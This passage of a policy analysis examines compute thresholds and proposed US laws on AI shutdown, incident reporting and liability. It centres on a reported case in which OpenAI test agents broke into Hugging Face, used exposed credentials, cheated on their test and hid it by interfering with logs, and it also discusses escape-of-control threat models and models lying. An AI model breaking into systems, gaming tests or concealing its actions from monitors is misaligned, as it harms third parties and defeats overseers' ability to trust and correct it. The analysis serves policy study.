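Legitimate companies already use Kimi models to develop their own AI products. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. The coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent.

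The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploiting software flaws compared with its other results. American hosted models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer that trains on their answers collects few examples of hacking. If that is right, refusals not only deny help to the person asking but also keep the skill out of models trained on the answers. This protection disappears when a developer distills from a larger open model that has lost its safeguards.

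A small model also can't store as much knowledge as a large one. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. If the pattern holds for hacking, a model with about Kimi K3's ability could run on home computers in 2027, and its training would have used too little compute to trigger any current threshold.

### The case for open weights

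Open weights let users adapt a model to their own needs and work on it together, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. They also let defenders run a model on their own machines without sending details of a breach to another company.

After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

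There is some evidence that hosted models get in defenders' way. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 and its rivals on 80 coding tasks, some of which involved security. Claude Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a fallback, and OpenAI's cyber safeguard intervened on ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks. Moonshot chose the tasks and has an interest in the comparison, and some of the refusals may have been sensible. But a defender whose request looks like an attacker's has a reason to keep an open model at hand for use during an attack.

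Restricting open models in one country could make that country less safe. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary column, argues that an American ban would hinder American researchers while everyone else, including attackers, kept using the models. It adds that a ban could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

Henry Papadatos, who runs the French safety group SaferAI, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Epoch AI's work on the Firefox browser illustrates this. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A defender with the same model can write a fix sooner, but users aren't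 protected until it reaches their computers.

UK AISI makes a narrower argument that I find more useful for deciding what to restrict. Open models trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. On that view, the harm from publishing a model depends on how much defenders have done by then. The harm was probably tolerable for Kimi K3, which did not take control of the target in any of 41 browser tests. It would be much worse for a model that completes the network attack seven times out of ten, and the release could not be undone.

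### What Washington has proposed

Kimi K3 set off a public argument in July about whether the United States should ban Chinese open models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, linked the argument to the models' growing use overseas. No general ban followed. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by mid-October the government hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply, in response to the distillation allegations. Zhou describes narrower measures instead, including bans on government purchases and support for American open models. Anthropic, which reported industrial-scale attempts to distill its Claude models, has added its own technical barriers.

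In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill distinguishes models by country of origin, whereas coverage under the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release depends on how developers distribute them. The framework reportedly covers certain closed models but no open ones so far.

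A rule based on nationality would cover both the Qwen model and Kimi K3, while no compute threshold above 3 × 10^24 operations covers both. But the rule would miss an American open model stripped of its safeguards, and it would be hard to apply to a model like Inkling, which an American company trained partly on a Chinese model's output. A ban on government purchases would not have hindered APT28, which used a free model to attack Ukraine and did not depend on sales to the US government.

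## The Hugging Face intrusion and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a task by itself, broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Nobody there had told them to attack anyone. The models were among the most capable in the world, and OpenAI was one of the richest AI companies. Legislators wrote compute triggers with cases much like this one in mind.

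### What the two companies disclosed

Hugging Face was the first to report the intrusion, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July. The company said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous agent system had carried it out from end to end. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets, and its published software packages were clean. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

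Hugging Face staff wanted AI help to read the intruder's log, which had more than 17,000 entries. The hosted models they tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so staff ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own machines.

Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was behind the intrusion. It suggested either a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model without any. Both guesses implied a human attacker, and both were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests so that the test would show their full ability. The agents went into Hugging Face's production database to find the answers to the test.

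For five days, then, a legislator who wanted to respond would have been guessing, and might well have blamed open weights.

The known damage was small. OpenAI added on 28 July that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, an unreleased research prototype that it never meant to sell. In these statements, neither company reported injuries or estimated the intrusion's cost. Hugging Face later published a 23-page report, which a writer for Fortune (2026) compared to a science-fiction novel.

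### What came out later

OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate some of the findings on 30 September. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for the test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the board as unsanctioned.

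Painter also testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. He called the Hugging Face hack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort. The attempts to deceive OpenAI's staff are more serious evidence of loss of control than a test spilling over into someone else's servers, which is how the episode looked in July. They also matter for the legal definitions below.

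By the end of September, AI firms had disclosed several more cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### The bill was already written

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, announced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July. Their announcement cited the intrusion, but the bill does not appear to have been written in response to it. The draft they posted is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI did. The agents had probably got in by 13 July, since Hugging Face described them moving through its systems over a weekend.

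Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* gives these dates correctly, but its headline wrongly puts the bill's introduction before the breach. Lieu and Moran wrote the bill before the disclosures and introduced it afterward.

The sponsors also cited an event that did come before the draft. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware. If either event shaped the text, this one is more likely, because the government had just used a law meant for something else to take models offline, and the bill would give it a power designed for that purpose.

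The intrusion brought the bill publicity, and perhaps momentum, but it can't explain why the bill has a compute trigger. In August Lieu argued that Congress had to pass the bill that year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

Senator Mark Warner also cited the incident when he introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, but he had already released a discussion draft on 29 June, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

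### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The compute trigger is in dollars. An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. Heim and Koessler put 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, which gives:

($100 million ÷ $70 million) × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

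That is a little above the 10^26 in the state laws, but it will rise as better chips make computing cheaper. If the price of cloud computing per operation halves, a developer can use 2.9 × 10^26 operations before reaching the dollar threshold. Better training methods also let developers do more with each operation, and both changes can bring capable models under the threshold. The leading models would take a while to get there. Training one with 10^27 operations, roughly the current level, would cost $700 million at the 2024 rate, so prices would have to fall sevenfold first.

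The bill's wording is also looser than California's. It refers to computing power used to *develop* a system, and a regulator could argue that this includes failed experiments and generating training data.

A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets three conditions:

1. It operates a covered system, or a product that incorporates one.
2. It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
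3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

California's size test uses the same figure but counts all of a developer's revenue, while the draft counts only revenue from the covered technology. On a strict reading, a model launched this year earned nothing last year, so its developer would have no obligations for it until it had been on sale for a while. The Secretary would probably treat a company's successive models as one technology, but the draft doesn't settle this. It exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

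### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident", all of which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.)

| Kind of incident | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Unintended conduct by the system that kills people or causes economic damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million |
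| Hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend | No |

The harm threshold is far below California's, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act (2026), introduced in the House the same month, uses California's figures. Three of the four kinds require no harm, which is appropriate because a system that hides its actions from its monitors is alarming even before it hurts anyone.

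The second kind might also cover some misuse. It includes conduct "unintended by a developer or operator", and if a terrorist used a flagship chatbot to kill 12 people, the developer presumably wouldn't have intended the chatbot's part in it. It is less clear whether giving advice counts as conduct that "causes" a death. The Tumbler Ridge shooting wouldn't qualify in any case, because eight victims are too few.

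### Duties, orders and fines

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The rules could set out graduated steps if there is evidence of a credible risk, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability, or moving its users to an earlier version. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says this would match the government's tools to the severity of the incident.

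The emergency power is narrower. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so a credible warning isn't enough. The Secretary can then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell its users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied, and the government then checks its compliance.

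An appeal doesn't pause the order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher maximum, a company that only just met the revenue condition would owe a year's covered revenue after 25 days.

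### The yearly power to redefine

The Secretary must also update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The first rules on shutdown are due within the same 90 days, so the $100 million and $500 million figures could be removed before any company had to build a shutdown capability.

The draft requires the Secretary to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance national-security abilities such as hacking or biological weapons, what the systems can do, and how companies deploy them and release their weights. It sets no upper or lower limit on the compute figure. A Secretary could halve the figure, multiply it by ten or replace it with a capability trigger, whereas regulators could raise the threshold in the FRONTIER Act but not lower it.

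This makes the bill an unusual kind of compute trigger, because it gives the government a starting threshold that can be dropped without another act of Congress. How well the threshold lasted would depend on who held the office.

The power doesn't extend to the definition of a covered incident, so the Secretary couldn't remove the exclusion for testing.

### Would the bill have covered the intrusion?

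GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading model and very likely passed the $100 million mark, and OpenAI easily meets the revenue condition. The unreleased prototype is a harder case because OpenAI neither sold it nor offered it to outsiders. The Act is best read as covering OpenAI because of its commercial models, which would make the prototype a covered system too, but a lawyer could dispute this.

The agents' behaviour fits two of the four kinds of incident. They broke into another company to find test answers, a goal nobody at OpenAI intended, and their interference with logs to hide cheating looks like concealment from a monitoring mechanism. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they resisted an instruction to shut down, and the damage appears to be far below $100 million.

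The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, which is structured testing in any ordinary sense of the words, so the exclusion seems to apply. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power.

The Secretary could still argue that the test ended where OpenAI's control did, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's live servers. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so the argument would have to rely on common sense. An appeal doesn't pause an order, so the Secretary's reading would hold until a court rejected it.

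The sponsors had a good reason to exclude testing. Safety testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding what they can do. If every such result triggered a federal report and a possible shutdown order, companies would have a reason to test less. But the exclusion also covers behaviour that escapes the test. Lieu and Moran had two days between OpenAI's disclosure and their announcement, and the text they posted was still stamped 13 July. Limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test would probably fix the problem.

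Even without the exclusion, an order would have come late. Hugging Face had stopped the agents before OpenAI contacted it, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly within about a week of Hugging Face's detection, well inside the 15-day limit. The bill would have helped more if having to maintain a tested way of halting its own agents had led OpenAI to notice and stop them sooner. That is plausible, though the draft focuses on cutting off customers and doesn't mention internal research.

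### A small or open-weight model

Someone could try a similar attack with a small open model, such as the 30-billion-parameter model from the first section. That model would cost under $2 million to train, less than a fiftieth of the bill's threshold. A model that size could hardly do today what OpenAI's did, but distillation is closing the gap.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | A 30-billion-parameter open model |
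|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million of computing power | Very likely | Unknown | No |
| Developer earned $500 million from it | Yes, counting earlier versions | Probably not | Very unlikely |
| Developer could stop every copy | Yes | No | No |

Moonshot's revenue would probably exempt Kimi K3. Publishing weights for download also may not count as offering a system through a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism", so a developer that only published weights might fall outside the bill however large its model was.

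The bill could apply to an American cloud company that hosted a large open model and earned enough from it. The Secretary could order that company to shut down its copy, but customers could move to another host or run the model themselves.

The yearly redefinition allows the Secretary to consider the release of weights, and so to cover open developers. But nobody can recall published weights, so requiring open developers to keep the ability to cut off users would in effect ban them from publishing weights. The draft doesn't mention such a ban. Congress would be leaving the question of whether to allow open weights, one of the most disputed in AI policy, to an annual rule.

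### The Senate hearing and the liability bill

On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", with the Hugging Face intrusion as its main example. The subcommittee's chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had already written to OpenAI and called its conduct "reckless", according to IAPP. He invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

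Prosecuting the intrusion would be hard under existing law. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's agents broke in, but no person at OpenAI told them to. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he wouldn't pursue a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thinks the defence weakens with each such incident, since only the first company could claim not to have known that its models might do this.

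Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that the published reports would be a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He recommended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction rather than money, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

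Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The fullest account is a Taiwanese one, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the federal hacking law so that two groups face criminal and civil liability:

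- operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage
- developers who fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking, when they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it

Press accounts of the bill mention no compute threshold, revenue condition or minimum number of deaths. In the case of the intrusion, the bill's test for developers would depend on whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, since it was measuring their ability to do so.

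The bill could also cover a small company that released a hacking agent without safeguards, which no compute trigger would cover. The bill's effect on open-weight developers is harder to predict. If anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights in a few days, a prosecutor might argue that publishing a capable model was unreasonable. Developers could reply that an open model helped Hugging Face defend against the intrusion.

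Legislators wrote this bill after an incident involving the kind of model that compute triggers select, yet they seem to have left compute out of it. That may only be because liability law deals with acts and their consequences. The bill would leave compute triggers in place.

The witnesses' other proposals also had little to do with model size. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked for independent evaluations throughout development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the government to move computing power away from automated AI research, according to 葉. That proposal concerns how companies use their chips, regardless of the size of the models they train.

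Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly worried about losing to China. That week, the White House had announced a voluntary safety commitment from AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding".

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, had introduced a second bill on 25 June, also before the intrusion. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, contains no compute figure and would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model could do the things that developers must report. Compute could be one of the "other thresholds", but the draft emphasises capability more.

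Developers would have seven days to report, compared with 15 under the Kill Switch Act. They would have to report attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, stolen weights, and dangerous hacking or weapons abilities, even if nobody has used them. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck or someone else's actions prevented harm.

The exclusion for testing is much tighter. A developer can leave out evasive behaviour only if all of these are true:

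1. It came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
2. The model wasn't in production use.
3. The behaviour gives no indication of how the model would behave in production.

OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but the agents also cheated, hid the cheating and broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it designed the evaluation to produce all of that behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol was also on sale at the time. The intrusion would almost certainly be reportable if Commerce had designated the models.

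The bill also handles modified models better than the EU's one-third rule. Anyone who fine-tunes a model so that it meets a threshold becomes a covered developer, however little compute the fine-tuning took, and there is no revenue condition. In practice, the duty would still work best for hosted models.

The bill gives the government no power to stop a model. The government couldn't use a developer's report to regulate or take enforcement action against that developer, except to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty itself. That should make companies more willing to report, but it also means the bill would need to be paired with something like the Kill Switch Act.

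### Where the bills stand

| Bill | Compute term | Written before or after the disclosures | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | None fixed; Commerce could add one | Before | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | $100 million of computing power, open to change every year | Before, though introduced after | House committee |
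| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley–Murphy) | None reported | After | Introduced in the Senate |

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed the reporting bill with one sponsor and no amendments over the summer. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the shutdown bill as still in committee in late August. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and best practices for securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

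None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

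## How well training compute picks out models that could escape control

Compute triggers suit a case like the Hugging Face intrusion much better than they suit voice cloning or fake nudes. The argument for this has several steps, and critics have disputed most of them.

To escape control, an AI system would have to work for a long time without help, recover from its own mistakes, and hide what it was doing from the people monitoring it. It would probably also have to hack, either to reach systems outside its permissions or to copy itself somewhere else. If it could also do AI research, it could help build its own successors, and people would have less time to react. A model used to clone a voice for fraud needs none of these abilities.

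The abilities a model would need to escape control are at the edge of what models can do, and new abilities have usually appeared first in the models trained with the most compute. A rule that picks out those models lets people examine them before the abilities spread. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 newsletter essay, calls such dangers "anticipated" risks, meaning that no model has the ability yet but one may soon. The essay concedes that thresholds are a poor tool against sexual imagery.

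A company can lose control of a model while using it only in-house, for instance to write code or run experiments. A rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale, or when sales reach a set figure, doesn't cover this period, but a compute trigger can apply from the first day of training.

A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, but its abilities can seem to appear all at once. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and co-authors, cites arithmetic as an example. Early versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps are an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring. The paper answers that all-or-nothing scoring is often the kind that matters. A break-in, for instance, fails if the hacker gets past only nine of ten locks.

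Training compute may indicate whether a model could deceive its developers, but the argument leaves out whether it would try, which depends on how they trained it. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, similarly argues that safety work, the choice of data and the setting in which people use a model all change its overall risk without changing the amount of training compute.

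### What 2026 has added

In the July hacking tests of Kimi K3, the best American models, whose developers have the most chips, scored well above the Chinese ones, as the argument predicts. But none of the developers publishes these models' training compute, so outsiders can't measure how closely the scores track it.

The Hugging Face intrusion is another example. The agents hacked and hid their cheating, and a trigger that took effect only at release would never have applied to the prototype that OpenAI didn't mean to sell.

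Models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations can lie. At the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo Research showed GPT-4 making an illegal insider trade and then lying about it, without being told to do either. According to Pistillo's article, GPT-4 was trained with about a fifth of 10^26 operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one. A model that can lie is still a long way from one that can get away with lying while it does something dangerous.

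The evidence on how well AI models can do AI research is harder to interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the testing group METR, finds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The tests covered public models, but the models that would matter most for loss of control are those a company uses internally before anyone else has access.

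Open models have matched the hacking ability of the best closed models in six to seven months. A trigger that catches an ability when it first appears therefore gives only about that much time before open models have it too.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a pre-trained model attempts problems, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Since OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024, developers have used this method to teach models to reason at length before they answer.

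Reasoning training can raise a model's scores a lot for the compute it uses. In 2025, Epoch AI and a policy team from Google DeepMind compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same base model with reasoning training added. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50 to 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. For R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 10 to 71 per cent.

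If the developer of the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples added reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as the original training, the total would rise from 2.7 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^24 operations. That is still about a third of the European threshold, but the resulting model could be very different.

The same thing happens with leading models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. The best score on that index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

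California and the EU count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward their thresholds. Epoch AI and its collaborators reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If that went on for long, the totals would pass the thresholds on their own. But a plain sum treats an operation of reinforcement learning as equal to one of pre-training, even though the first adds far more ability. It also leaves out the compute used to train the separate models that grade the attempts.

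A better defense of compute thresholds is that they only have to identify the right models, not rank them. Reasoning training works well only on a strong base model, and Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to keep appearing among the developers that use the most compute. This defense seems right for the half-dozen largest developers, which will cross the threshold anyway, but it doesn't help with a small company that has a good training method.

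### Longer reasoning at run time

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it think for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Compute thresholds don't count these operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute at run time can have the same effect as about 100 times more training compute. For mathematics and coding, they think a further 1,000-fold increase at run time raises this to 1,000 or 10,000 times.

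A rough calculation shows how cheap that can be. When the 30-billion-parameter model writes a 10,000-token answer, it uses:

2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^4 = 6 × 10^14 operations

An A100 does that in about two seconds at its rated speed. A thousand times as much computation would take about half an hour. If the estimate holds, the model would then perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times the American threshold. The estimate may well not hold, because Pistillo and Villalobos derived it from experiments that others designed for other purposes, and they say it applies only within limits.

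The user needs this compute again for every answer. One hard problem takes half an hour on one chip, but a million of them would keep 3,200 A100s busy for a week. Long reasoning therefore helps a lone hacker with one target or a company with an enormous number of chips. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents for the test that led to the intrusion. Companies with that many chips also train the largest models, so the gap in the compute count matters less than it first seems for loss of control inside a big laboratory.

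Some researchers would rather monitor models directly while they are running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how people run models, and finds that major providers already sell the technology behind 15 of them. None was adequate against an uncooperative government running its own models. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model. Ansari keeps compute thresholds as a first screen but rejects the claim that training compute determines ability at the frontier.

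### Better algorithms and OpenAI's loss curve

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, and the legal count doesn't reflect those gains either. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures a model's prediction errors on data it hasn't seen, in this case a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of five means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

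Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second.

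The scaling laws that justify compute thresholds predict the opposite, since each further drop in loss takes more compute than the one before. Either OpenAI used much more compute in 2026 or each operation started to yield more improvement. The first would be good for compute triggers, because the compute count would rise along with ability, while the second would be bad for them. The loss figures alone don't show which happened.

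A METR staff member, in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, offers a more ordinary explanation. According to the post, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research to one model around March 2026, and followed that with larger runs. If so, the acceleration came partly from using up a backlog of research, which can't happen every year, and partly from extra compute, which a threshold does count.

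It is also unclear whether the fall in loss means much for ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad capability indices show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output.

If the gain from better algorithms doubles every nine months, as estimated, it would have doubled eight times from 2019 to 2025, for a factor of 256. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by training small models with each year's published methods and each year's public data. Better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better model design the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44, well short of 256.

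Run size may explain part of the difference. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold, and some improvements help only in big runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts compute by about a tenth at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. This is the best technical reply to the algorithms objection. If efficiency gains are largest in the largest runs, small models catch up more slowly than the headline figures imply, and the models trained with the most compute remain the most capable.

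One proposal is to count "effective compute", which would adjust the threshold for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. This doesn't solve the problem with a fixed threshold, and Pistillo and his co-authors note that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

Pachocki suggests measuring loss instead. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measures, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response but sees drawbacks. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, and a limit on it would push laboratories to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment problems. Laboratories could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Writing a loss limit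 into law would also be difficult, because a loss score is meaningful only for a particular set of test data, and once a law names the data, developers have a reason to train on it.

### Splitting a run and growing a model

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises a different worry, that a developer could train one model across several data centres. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 526,000 A100 chips for a week at their rated speed. A developer could instead use about 2,000 at each of ten sites for half a year, and no single site would stand out.

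Splitting a training run across data centres doesn't change the developer's obligations under the European and American rules, which count all the operations that went into the model, wherever the chips were. It does work against rules that require data centres to identify any customer who buys enough compute for a very large model. Ball points out that such rules show evaders exactly how to avoid them. But the developer has to keep billions of parameters synchronized across distant sites, and Ball doubts that the extreme version, with thousands of scattered computers, will ever work. Transformer adds that a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

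Model expansion is less conspicuous and is legal. A developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training, so the new model starts with much of what the old one had learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training from scratch. With a 76 per cent reduction, a developer could use 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, to build a model that would otherwise need 4 × 10^25. With a 20 per cent reduction, the same number of operations would produce a model that would otherwise need only 1.2 × 10^25. They want regulators to include the saved compute in the model's total.

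They propose similar corrections for other cases. Fine-tuning would count once it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute, because that is roughly where it starts to measurably improve general performance (by about 2 per cent). When a developer uses one model to help train another, including by distillation, the correction would allow for a compute saving of up to tenfold.

Each correction is reasonable, but together they take away much of the appeal of compute, which is that anyone can calculate it. A regulator who has to decide whether an expansion saved 20 or 76 per cent is making a technical judgement, which the developer can contest much as it could contest a test result.

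### How many models will cross

Two models had passed 10^23 operations by 2017, and more than 200 had by the time Pistillo and his co-authors wrote. The number of models above the higher thresholds is also growing, though how fast is unclear.

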